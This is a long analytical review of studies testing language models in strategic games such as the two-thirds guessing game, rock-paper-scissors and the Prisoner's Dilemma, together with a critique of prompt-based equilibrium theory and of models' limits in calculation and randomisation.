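*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) entered recent models into recorded guessing games between people. The best, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, won 17% of sessions, while GPT-5.6 Sol won 10% and GPT-5.4 won 8%. How good 17% is depends on group size, since an average player in a group of ten wins 10% of the time. GPT-4.1, a conversational model, did better than OpenAI's newer reasoning models.

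The newer models may have guessed too low. In a separate task, Huang and colleagues compared models' opening guesses with people's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra were both 35.5 points away on average, while GPT-4.1 was 25.1 points away. A model that always guessed 0 would also be 35.5 points away if people's guesses averaged 35.5. But once the models had seen earlier rounds, GPT-5.4 predicted people's next guesses almost as well as GPT-4.1 did, so this explanation may hold only for the opening round.

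### Sixteen guessing games with five models

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev et al., 2025) recreated 16 settings from five earlier studies of people and tested Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each prompt described the opponents, for example as first-year economics students, and told the model that its skills and knowledge matched theirs. Every model answered 50 times in each setting and explained its choice each time. GPT-4o classified the 4,000 explanations and found strategic reasoning in all but 23.

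All five models adapted to the opponents described. They guessed lower against conference audiences than against students, and lower against high scorers on a test of reflective thinking than against low scorers. In one version of the second comparison, Gemini's guesses averaged 0.4 against the high scorers and 24.9 against the low scorers.

The models mostly guessed lower than people had in the same setting, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude from this that the models overestimated their opponents' sophistication. But a player who judges the group correctly should also guess lower than its average, so it is fairer to compare the models' guesses with the number that would have won, which is the human average multiplied by the target fraction. The table shows this comparison for the four 18-player settings with a published human average.

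| Opponents and target | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half the average | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, two-thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, two-thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
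| Game theory conference audience, two-thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The models guessed too low in 11 of the 20 cases and too high in the other nine, so the overestimation wasn't general. Llama always guessed too low. It was the closest to equilibrium in every setting and the furthest from the winning number in three of the four. The results are also harder to interpret because a model told that it has a student's skills may be imitating a student as well as trying to win.

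An earlier study of gambles found a clearer case of models overestimating people's rationality. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the option with the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Without this chain of thought, the correlation for GPT-4o's predictions was only 0.28, so it didn't assume rationality under every prompt.

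More recent models still portray people inaccurately, partly by making them too alike. Across the tasks in BehaviorBench, the leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53% to 70% of the spread in human answers. They did better when Huang and colleagues asked them to describe the whole range of people's choices. Over nine game situations, GPT-5.6 Sol's description was 6.5 points from the human distribution on average, while its own first moves were 24.9 points away. A model can therefore have useful information about how people play that its own moves don't reflect.

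Models' guesses also depend on model size and the wording of the prompt. In the two-thirds game against students, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters guessed 53 on average, about what random guessing gives, while one with 405 billion averaged 17.7. Replacing words in the prompt with synonyms raised GPT-4o mini's guess from 22.2 to 33.5. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, a 2025 study of simulated agents, found that the agents reasoned only between levels 0 and 1, less deeply than people do.

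### The two-player version

With two players, nobody needs to predict the opponent. The average of two numbers is their midpoint, so the target, two-thirds of the average, lies below the midpoint unless both numbers are 0. The lower number is therefore always closer to the target and wins. Choosing 0 beats every positive number and ties with another 0, while any positive number loses to a lower one. Zero is a weakly dominant strategy, meaning it is never worse than another choice and sometimes better.

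None of the models' 500 explanations for this version made that argument. Against first-year students, the models' average guesses ran from 18.7 for Llama to 26.0 for GPT-4o, so they were still reasoning as if they were in a large group. People also find this hard, and in the original experiment only 10% of students and 37% of a conference audience chose 0. But unlike in a large group, a wrong belief about the opponent can't excuse the mistake here. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

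### Rock-paper-scissors

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared six models with data from human experiments. Three were conversational models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) and three were reasoning models (o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1). Their version of rock-paper-scissors had uneven payoffs. A tie gave both players 2 points and most wins split the points 3 to 1, but rock beat scissors by 4 to 0. In equilibrium, each player chooses paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against that mixture, all three moves earn 2 points on average. Rock, for example, earns

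¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 4 = 2

Someone who plays each move a third of the time is easier to exploit, because always playing rock earns 2.33 against them.

Each model played 50-round matches against itself and the other five models. Both people and models chose the three moves about equally often. This doesn't necessarily mean they failed to find the equilibrium, because the prompt gave only the order of the payoffs (winning highest, then tying, then losing). Players had to learn the exact payoffs from the results.

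The next choice depended on the last result in 63 of 126 model runs and for 36 of 90 people. After a loss, many models switched to the move that would have beaten the opponent's last move. This is a level-1 reply to an opponent expected to repeat a winning move.

Zheng and colleagues then had the models play against two simple programs. After a win, one program usually repeated its move, and the other usually switched to the move it had just beaten.

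| Average wins minus losses over 50 rounds | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Program that repeats after winning | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| Program that switches after winning | +6.4 | −6.4 |

The models' habit after losing can explain both of their results. Suppose the program's rock has just beaten a model's scissors, and the model changes to paper. The first program repeats rock and loses. The second changes to scissors and wins again, and it keeps winning if neither player's habit changes. People adapted to the second program, but the models hardly did. DeepSeek-R1 did worst, with 20 more losses than wins on average. It would have done better with the equilibrium mixture, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Most of the differences between individual models are less reliable, since each model played each program only three times.

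### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the same study, players in the Prisoner's Dilemma got 65 each if both cooperated and 35 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the other player got 10. Some games had a fixed number of rounds. In others, a simulated die roll after each round determined whether the game continued. The table shows how often players cooperated.

| Game | People | All six models | Claude 3.5 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
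|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed round | 10% | 16% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% chance of continuing | 9% | 33% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| 50% chance of continuing | 27% | 38% | 100% | 9% | 2% |
| 75% chance of continuing | 38% | 38% | 99% | 4% | 1% |

The first two games are the same game described in two ways, since a game with no chance of continuing lasts one round. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 38% of rounds under one description and 100% under the other. Caring about the other player could explain either rate, but not why the rate changed with the description.

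A selfish player can do better by cooperating if the game is likely enough to continue. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect for good. At a 75% chance of continuing, a game lasts four rounds on average, so cooperating throughout earns 4 × 65 = 260, while defecting at once earns 100 + 3 × 35 = 205. At 50%, a game lasts two rounds on average, and the totals are 130 and 135. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium at 75% but not at 50%. People cooperated more at 75% than at 50%, but the models on average did not.

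Defecting every time is an equilibrium in all four games, and o1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always defected. But two players who always defect earn 35 a round when they could have earned 65. Claude 3.7, another reasoning model, cooperated about two-thirds of the time in the games with a die. The prompt told every model that it was a university student, which makes the cooperation harder to interpret.

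An earlier study found that refusing to cooperate can be a best reply. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models from 2022 and 2023 in ten-round games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner who had defected once and then always cooperated. Defecting against such a partner earned 10 points a round, while cooperating earned 8. GPT-4 defected throughout even when the prompt described the partner's moves in advance.

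### Predicting a move without acting on it

GPT-4 made a mistake that lowered its score in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. A match gave 10 points to the player who preferred that activity and 7 to the other, and a mismatch gave neither player any points. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two activities. GPT-4 always chose its own favourite, so it scored in only half the rounds. Over ten rounds, it would get 50 points this way, while matching the program every round would give it 85.

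When asked for the partner's next move, GPT-4 predicted the pattern correctly from the fifth round onwards. It coordinated better when prompted to make this prediction before choosing its own move. The prompt can therefore change which strategies a model uses, even if the model's knowledge of the game stays the same.

The problem persists in models newer than GPT-4. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found broken links between observations, beliefs and actions in three open models, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss 20B. The games included simplified poker and contests with randomly drawn payoffs.

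### Frontier models against the equilibrium

*GENSTRAT* (2026) matched ten models against equilibrium strategies in 27 solved games, with each model playing both sides of the same deals. The frontier models broke even. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, chose an optimal action 99% of the time. On the hardest games, most other frontier models did so 87% to 95% of the time.

Breaking even against an equilibrium strategy is only weak evidence that a model plays the equilibrium itself. In Zheng and colleagues' version of rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chose rock would also break even against the equilibrium mixture, and no other move would have earned more. An opponent who noticed the pattern would play paper and win every round. The result shows that frontier models rarely make outright mistakes, but it doesn't rule out predictable play.

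### Do models retrieve textbook solutions?

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes that people and models arrive at their choices by different routes:

human choice = classical solution + δ

model's choice = classical solution

The correction δ is the gap between people's choice and the ideal one that results from their limited computation. The solutions to famous games appear in many textbooks and papers, so Teo argues that a model can retrieve a solution without working it out, which avoids the human error. In the two-thirds game with students, δ would be about 37 for people, while Llama 4's average of 2.8 is close to the classical solution of 0.

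The other models fit the hypothesis less well. GPT-4o averaged 22 in the same game, which is the level-2 guess. Teo allows a level-k choice to count as the classical solution when the Nash equilibrium is an implausible description of behaviour. But if the baseline can be 0 for one model and 22 for another, the hypothesis rules out very little.

The two-player guessing game is a more direct problem for Teo's hypothesis. The models missed its solution, even though it has been in the research literature since at least 2008. They may have retrieved the reasoning for the more famous large-group version, but in that case retrieval caused the error. Teo's own survey includes another difficulty, a 2023 finding that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. People were therefore closer to the classical solution, which is to defect. The reasoning models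 o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected almost every time, which fits the hypothesis better, but Teo accepts that such models do compute, within limits set by their computing budget and the length of text they can handle.

Teo also proposes tests to distinguish human errors from model errors. One is whether earlier rounds influence later choices, which Teo expects in people but not in models. The rock-paper-scissors results count against this, since choices in half of the model runs depended on the previous result. Another test is rewording the question, which should change a retrieved answer more than a human one. GPT-4o mini's guesses changed a lot with synonyms, but Claude Sonnet 4's average in the same game only moved from 16.2 to 17.0.

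In unfamiliar games, where models have no solution to retrieve, Teo expects them to make errors that reflect their training data. In the uneven rock-paper-scissors game, models played the equal thirds that solve the ordinary game. This seems to fit the prediction, but people did the same, and neither group knew the exact payoffs at the start. The failures of open models in games with random payoffs also fit, although those games may have been harder. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect record would be strong evidence against retrieval if the solutions to its 27 games were not in its training data.

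A better test would keep the difficulty the same and make the game harder to recognise. Alekseenko and colleagues came close to this by presenting the guessing game as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot. In the two-thirds game with students, the averages for Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini moved by less than 1.5 points. Llama's average fell from 2.8 to exactly 0, the equilibrium, so it either recognised the game despite the disguise or worked out the answer.

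## How can reasoning be the best available and still miss the equilibrium?

A Nash equilibrium assumes that each player can choose any action with any probability. Someone who plays through a language model has fewer choices, because they can only get behaviour that some prompt produces. If no available prompt leads to the best reply, they can pick the best prompt and still do worse than an unrestricted player. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) formalises this idea as a game. The idea resembles bounded optimality, with prompts for a fixed model taking the place of programs for a fixed machine.

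### A game played with prompts

The game has two players, A and D, and an ordinary payoff table. One round runs as follows:

1. Each player receives some information, such as a record of the opponent's past moves.
2. Each player picks a prompt from a set available to them. The prompt might contain a rule of thumb, a way of framing the problem or a chain of thought to follow.
3. Each player's model turns the information and the prompt into a probability for every action. The model itself stays fixed.
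4. Each player's action is drawn from those probabilities, and the table gives the payoffs.

If A uses prompt x and D uses prompt y, A's expected payoff is

U_A(x, y) = sum over all action pairs (a, d) of P_A(a | x) × P_D(d | y) × u_A(a, d)

where P_A(a | x) is the probability that A's model takes action a after reading prompt x and A's information, and u_A(a, d) is A's payoff from the table.

Zhu uses "mindset" to mean the combination of a player's information, prompt set and model. Two players who use the same model can therefore have different mindsets if one knows more or has more prompts to choose from.

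A reasoning equilibrium is a pair of prompts, x* and y*, from which neither player gains by switching:

U_A(x*, y*) ≥ U_A(x, y*) for every prompt x available to A

and likewise for D. Any pair of prompts that produces a Nash equilibrium is also a reasoning equilibrium, because a player who can't gain from any change in behaviour can't gain from a change of prompt. The reverse doesn't hold. A player may have no better prompt even though a better action exists.

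### Why an equilibrium exists

If each player has a finite list of prompts, a table of U_A and U_D for every pair of prompts defines an ordinary game in which the actions are prompts. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. So a reasoning equilibrium exists if players may pick their prompts at random with chosen probabilities. Zhu states this theorem without proof, but it follows directly from Nash's.

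The players sometimes need to randomise. If each has three prompts, which make the model play rock, paper and scissors, at least one player will want to switch from any fixed pair of prompts. Requiring a finite list of prompts is less restrictive, because a model reads a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Even the set of all possible prompts is therefore finite, although it is far too large to search.

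### The utility gap

Zhu's other theorem compares the best prompt with the best unrestricted strategy. Hold the opponent's behaviour fixed, and let u* be the most a player could earn with any mixture of actions and ũ* the most they could earn with any of their prompts. Then

u* ≥ ũ*

Every prompt produces some mixture of actions, so the unrestricted player can choose any mixture the prompted player can. Having more options can't lower the highest payoff available to it.

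Against a fixed opponent, the gap is zero if one of the prompts makes the model reliably play the best single action. No mixture of actions can do better, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. The theorem also doesn't compare players' payoffs in a reasoning equilibrium with those in a Nash equilibrium, since the opponent may behave differently in the two.

### A rock-paper-scissors example that fails

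Zhu illustrates the theory with rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Player A can tell the model to exploit the opponent's most frequent move (x₁) or to choose uniformly (x₂). Player D can tell it to randomise (y₁) or to counter the last move (y₂). Zhu gives the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors as (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for x₁, (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) for y₂, and a third each for x₂ and y₁.

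| Prompts | A's payoff as stated | A's payoff from the stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and y₂ | 0.075 | 0 |
| x₂ and y₂ | 0.015 | 0 |
| x₁ and y₁ | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ and y₁ | not given | 0 |

Uniform play earns 0 against any strategy, so we only need to check x₁ against y₂. Against y₂, rock earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, paper earns 0 and scissors earns 0.1. Since x₁ leads to rock and scissors equally often, it also earns 0 on average.

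Zhu presents x₁ and y₂ as a reasoning equilibrium, supposing that neither player can do better by switching. This is false on the stated payoffs, because D loses 0.075 with y₂ and would break even with y₁. On the corrected payoffs, all four pairs have a payoff of 0, so the claim is true but trivial. The prompts also don't keep the players from the Nash equilibrium, because both players have a prompt for uniform play.

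### An example that works

Suppose instead that each player has two prompts. The rock-heavy prompt leads to rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and the paper-heavy prompt with probabilities (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The table shows the row player's expected payoff.

| | Column uses rock-heavy | Column uses paper-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Row uses rock-heavy | 0 | −1/16 |
| Row uses paper-heavy | 1/16 | 0 |

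The paper-heavy prompt is better whatever the other player does, so both players use it and average 0 per round. This is the only reasoning equilibrium, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium. Against an opponent who plays paper half the time, always playing scissors would win half the rounds and lose a quarter, for an average of 1/4 per round, so the utility gap is 1/4. Randomising between the two prompts wouldn't close the gap, because both lead to scissors a quarter of the time.

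Now give both players a third prompt that makes the model always play scissors. It beats the paper-heavy prompt by 1/4 but loses to the rock-heavy prompt by 1/4, so no fixed pair of prompts is stable any more. The players have to randomise, and in equilibrium they use the rock-heavy prompt 4/9 of the time, the paper-heavy prompt 4/9 of the time and the scissors prompt 1/9 of the time. The overall chance of rock is then

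4/9 × 1/2 + 4/9 × 1/4 = 1/3

and the chances of paper and scissors also come to 1/3, which is the Nash equilibrium. Zhu argues that players may have to expand their mindsets before they can reach the classical equilibrium, and in this example they do. Each player still earns 0 on average, but an unrestricted opponent can no longer beat them.

### When more options hurt

An extra prompt can't make a player worse off against a fixed opponent, but it can in a game, because the opponent may respond to the prompt's existence. Zhu acknowledges this without giving an example. The game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, is one.

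| | Column swerves | Column drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row drives straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose every prompt available to Row makes Row's model drive straight, and Column knows this. Column can swerve for 1 or crash for 0, so Column swerves and Row gets 4. Now add a prompt that makes Row's model swerve. Row driving straight while Column swerves is still an equilibrium, but so is the reverse, in which Row gets 1. In a third equilibrium, each player swerves half the time and averages 2. The new prompt can't raise Row's payoff above 4 and may lower it to 1.

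Row's advantage depended on Column knowing about the restriction. If Column had wrongly expected Row to swerve, both would have driven straight and got 0.

Restrictions can also help both players. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 3 and mutual defection gave each 1. If no prompt could make either model defect, both would get 3. Each would still have a utility gap of 2, because defecting against a cooperator would give 5. So a large gap doesn't mean the players would be better off without their limits.

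Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, study a similar game in which people or firms choose the whole agent, including its model, prompt and tools. In one invented example, two parties negotiating a contract can each use an expensive or a cheap model, and the second can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. In equilibrium both use the cheap model, the second party uses the tool, and each earns 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first party earns 4.62 and the second 3.85. The ban raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47 but leaves the second party slightly worse off. Unlike in Chicken, access to the tool mainly hurt the other player.

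They also used results from real negotiations between 13 language models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. With every model allowed, the combined payoff in equilibrium was about 0.073. Limiting both sides to a selection of Google's Gemini models raised it by about 11%. Which models a platform removes matters, because also allowing Gemini 1.5 Flash created another equilibrium with a lower combined payoff than in the unrestricted game.

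Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, used data from the same benchmark to study what happens when a new model becomes available to both sides. In their simulations, a regulator sets the market's rules to make the outcome as fair or efficient as possible. In one bargaining example, the two sides initially earned 0.49 and 0.50. After a new model was released, they earned 0.52 and 0.46, although neither used it. Under the old rules, the new model would have come into use and made the outcome less fair, so the regulator changed the rules, and under the new rules neither side wanted to use it.

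Across more than 50,000 simulated releases, Shapira and colleagues often found that one side gained while the other lost. In some settings, up to about three in ten of these cases involved a change of rules and a new model that neither side used. These calculations from recorded play between models show that options can hurt players outside specially constructed examples like Chicken, but not that such shifts have happened in real markets.

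### Is the account empty?

If a player has only one prompt, whatever the model does with it is the best available play. So someone who watches a model lose at rock-paper-scissors could always call its play optimal by choosing a small enough set of prompts afterwards.

The best answer is to fix the set of prompts before looking at the play, so that the theory makes predictions that can fail. In the example with two prompts, the theory predicts that both players will use the paper-heavy one and that adding a scissors prompt will change this.

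An experiment that predates Zhu's paper shows that researchers can do this with real models. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) had Google's PaLM 2 models schedule meetings, trade fruit and hold debates in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*. The strategies were short instructions from a fixed list, such as to sound assertive or submissive, and a language model scored the outcomes. The researchers computed an approximate equilibrium over these instructions. In the debates, a player who started without specific instructions gained 0.106 on average by switching to the computed strategy, but when both players already used it, further switching gained only 0.024. The other two tasks showed the same pattern with smaller numbers.

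However, the computed strategy was nearly stable only against other instructions on the list. In the fruit-trading task, Gemp and colleagues also used a program to search for new instructions. The list began with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and an option with no particular tone, and the equilibrium favoured "submissive". The program then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic" in turn, each time as the best reply it could find to the current equilibrium, and the equilibrium shifted as the list grew. Anyone who claims that a strategy is a reasoning equilibrium therefore needs to state which prompts were available.

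*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) reports tests of four model families in 53 environmental policy scenarios, with prompts that varied in whether they assigned the models a role and whether they showed the payoffs. Changing a single yes-or-no choice in the prompt's design changed how often the models reached a Nash equilibrium by up to 90 percentage points. A model's failure to reach equilibrium under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it would fail under every prompt.

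The opposite problem arises when the set of prompts is very large. An operator who can write anything can write "play scissors", and a model that follows instructions will do so. If every action has a prompt that reliably produces it, players can reproduce any mixture of actions by randomising over prompts. The reasoning equilibria then produce the same behaviour as the Nash equilibria, and the theory adds nothing to ordinary game theory. The theory is informative only when a real constraint keeps the player from good actions. For example, a model may refuse certain requests, or one prompt may have to serve in many different situations. In a negotiation, the best action may be a long series of messages that nobody can write out in advance.

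*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) analyses two such obstacles. One is a rule that limits what the model may output. Suppose a doctor asks for the probability that a patient needs urgent care, and a safety rule stops the model from giving any figure above 50%. If the true figure is 80%, the best permitted answer is 50%, however well the doctor words the request.

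The other obstacle is information that the prompt leaves out. If patients rate their pain as a whole number from 1 to 10, some with slightly different levels of pain will give the same number. Even a perfect model can't tell them apart, so its best guess is the middle of the range that the number covers. Mguni and colleagues prove that more data or a larger model can't remove errors of either kind, but a more informative prompt can reduce those caused by missing information. If patients could accurately report their pain to one decimal place, the average squared error would fall by a factor of 100. Like the utility gap theorem, these proofs assume that the ideal answer is out of reach. Experiments are needed to find out whether that is true for a particular model and task.

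### Finding a good prompt takes work

Zhu's definition compares prompts only by the payoffs they lead to, and ignores the cost of writing, testing and running them. A fixed cost for each prompt would be easy to include. Madmon and Tennenholtz subtract such costs from the payoffs, which leaves an ordinary finite game with at least one equilibrium. In the example with two prompts, if the paper-heavy prompt cost over 1/16 more per round than the rock-heavy one, both players would use the rock-heavy prompt instead.

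The existence theorem no longer guarantees an equilibrium if randomising itself lowers a player's payoff. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, show that rock-paper-scissors then has no Nash equilibrium. Whatever the opponent does, one of the three moves earns at least as much as any mixture and avoids the deduction for randomising, so neither player would randomise in equilibrium. But if each player sticks to one move, at least one of them can gain by switching. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) notes that in Halpern and Pass's framework an equilibrium always exists when there is no deduction for randomising.

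This problem is probably minor for language models, since picking a prompt at random takes almost no computation. Even if randomising took slightly more computation than not randomising, uniform play by both players would be nearly stable, because a player who stopped randomising would save only that small difference.

Searching for a prompt takes much more work. A more basic problem is that a player can't tell which prompt is best without knowing what each would earn against the opponent. In a small game, a player who could calculate that could more easily calculate the best action without the model. The theory therefore seems to move the hard calculation from choosing an action to choosing a prompt.

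Players can find good prompts by trial and error, which is how Gemp and colleagues found new instructions. Their program sampled candidates at random, tested them and kept the one that scored highest. They warn that this takes a very large amount of computation and that a limited search can't cover all of language. The search may therefore stop at the best prompt found so far, which needn't be a reasoning equilibrium over everything the player could have written.

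People also differ in how well they search. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) describes an experimental marketplace where people wrote instructions for AI agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The results varied at least as much as in negotiations between people, and who wrote the instructions often mattered more than the information or code the agents shared. If everyone had wanted the same thing and could find the best prompt without effort, the writer should hardly have mattered. Some writers may have had different goals, but the researchers also found large differences in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own goals.

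A defender of the theory could count a prompt as available only if the player has found it. The theory would then fit the behaviour of poor searchers, but without a separate account of which prompts people find, it would again be open to the charge of emptiness.

### Who chooses the prompt?

Zhu describes players who design prompts and send them to a language model, which suggests that the player is a person or firm. But the paper also says the whole process represents how an AI agent thinks, with the prompt standing for the agent's reasoning. Whose rationality is bounded depends on which interpretation we use.

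If an operator chooses the prompt, the reasoning equilibrium describes the operator's choice, and the model is a tool with limited settings. The prompt could be the operator's best even if the model's behaviour is far from optimal for its own goals, if it has any. If the model writes its own chain of thought, it generates that reasoning from its learned probabilities, and the definition doesn't explain why it would generate the best reasoning available. The claim that training makes it do so would need separate evidence.

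A defender can reply that the mathematics works for any chooser, as long as whoever applies it specifies who is choosing. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the people or firms that deploy the agents as the players. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, instead treat the model's provider as the player. In their theory, each provider tries to maximise the combined payoff of its many clients, who follow its instructions in games against one another.

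If each provider advises only one side of the game, such as only buyers, the equilibria produce the same overall play as the original game. New equilibria can appear when a provider advises both sides. Shaki and colleagues give an example using a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players get −2 each if both cooperate and −4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −5. One provider advises 90% of the clients on each side and another advises the remaining 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect.

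The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so they average

0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3

The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators and average −0.4. Each of the large provider's clients would do better by defecting, so the outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium among the clients. The providers can recommend any action and reason perfectly, so a departure from equilibrium can result from a mistake about who the player is rather than from limited reasoning. Shaki and colleagues present this as a future possibility, since developers currently tend to train models to help each user separately.

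### What experiments could add

Zhu's paper reports no experiment. Its rock-paper-scissors example uses action probabilities from an unnamed "chosen LLM", and Zhu doesn't explain how they were obtained. The paper offers a definition and two theorems, which don't need data, but Zhu would need data to show that the definition describes how people or models behave.

Zhu's later work does more to extend the theory than to test it. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) places the game in a wider framework for cybersecurity. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) adds a version in which one player, the leader, moves first. The leader's prompt produces a message, which the follower reads before choosing their own prompt. Because the leader may not know the follower's mindset, Zhu lets the leader act on a guess about how the follower responds to each message. In equilibrium, the leader's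 prompt is the best one given that guess, and no other guess available to the leader is closer to the follower's actual behaviour. This relaxes the assumption that players know how the opponent's model behaves. The paper uses an email scam aimed at a particular person as an example.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a large competition that came closer to the original game. In it, 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, so the agents differed mainly in their prompts. Participants practised in a test environment, received feedback from a preliminary round and had five days to submit a final prompt. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. Each prompt had to work in several settings, including a job negotiation that wasn't among the practice scenarios, so participants couldn't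 simply write out the best moves.

The results show why a prompt's value depends on what the negotiation rewards. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals but claimed less value in them. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't test whether the final prompts formed a reasoning equilibrium. Participants couldn't keep revising their prompts in response to the other finalists, and they competed for prizes based on several measures, including the impression their agents left on the other side. A participant might therefore accept a lower payoff in one negotiation to do better in the competition.

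A direct test would let participants see how every prompt scored against every other, revise their own and repeat this until few wanted to switch. Researchers could compute the reasoning equilibria from the table of scores and check whether the participants settled on one. They could then add their own prompts to measure how much better the participants could have done. The same approach could help test whether the models that kept losing to a simple rock-paper-scissors program in Zheng and colleagues' study were playing as well as they could have with any prompt available to their operators.

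## Which departures come from limits of the model?

A real limit of the model should show up under every prompt. Researchers have proposed that models are limited in how well they calculate without writing, choose at random, explore, look ahead and judge their own abilities. A model can overcome the limit on calculation by writing out steps or using a calculator, and the limit on randomising by using a random-number generator. The case for a fixed limit on exploration or foresight is weaker. Overconfidence has been harder to remove, and in tests so far it has often persisted despite both repeated failure and reasoning training.

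### Calculating without writing

A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one below. A longer prompt gives the layers more input to process but doesn't add more layers. If a calculation has more dependent steps than fit into one pass, the model can't finish it before it produces the next token. A chain of thought avoids this limit because the model can use each result it writes down as input to later passes. To work out 0.35 × 240 − 0.65 × 90, a model can write down 84, then 58.5, and then subtract, whereas a model that must answer at once has to do all three steps in a single pass.

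A game in *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) shows what can happen when a model has no room to write out its reasoning. In each cell, the first number is Row's prize and the second is Column's.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $400, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

If Column is equally likely to play either side, Top earns Row $250 on average and Bottom $150. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B played Row and had to answer with a single letter. In all 480 replies, it chose whichever action the prompt listed first. When it could reason in writing before answering, it chose Top almost every time. When Foster doubled the largest prize to $800, Gemma 4 chose Top in 92% of its immediate answers too. The larger difference in payoffs therefore affected its immediate choice, while the smaller one did so only after written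 reasoning. Gemma 4 may still have made the smaller comparison immediately, with its habit of picking the first option outweighing the result.

Simple comparisons can fit into one pass, as GPT-5.1's nearly risk-neutral choices without reasoning suggest.

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that a model's number of layers and the width of its internal representations set the maximum depth of reasoning it can carry out accurately, and that no training can raise it. Guo puts this maximum depth at between 19 and 31 for twelve model designs. Fine-tuning on worked solutions of the best length recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy.

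Guo also uses the ceiling to explain why systems with tools beat o3 and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from 2025, on software tasks. This is weaker evidence, because tools also let a system run its code and read the error messages, which would help even if there were no ceiling. The theory also has a gap, because Guo conjectures but doesn't prove that transformers (the design behind current language models) can't do arithmetic with remainders in general.

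The limit matters most when an application requires an immediate answer. An agent that can write out its steps or call a calculator can avoid most of it.

### Choosing at random

In Foster's game, Row wants to match Column's choice and Column wants to avoid a match, so a predictable player is easy to exploit. When the largest prize is $800, in equilibrium Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one-eighth of the time. Row then earns $187.50 on average and Column earns $150.

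Foster tested three open models and three smaller models from the leading laboratories. With reasoning on, all six chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time. Suppose Column knows that Row plays Top 95% of the time, and so always plays Right:

Column's average = 0.95 × $200 + 0.05 × $100 = $195

Row's average = 0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $200 = $105

Column gains 30% over the equilibrium payoff, and Row loses 44%.

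But playing Top isn't always a mistake. The prompt described a single decision against a stranger, and 96% of people in an earlier experiment also chose Top. Claude Haiku 5.5, in the role of Column, played Left 16.7% of the time. Against that mix, Top earns about $217 and Bottom $183, so always playing Top is the best reply to Haiku's own play.

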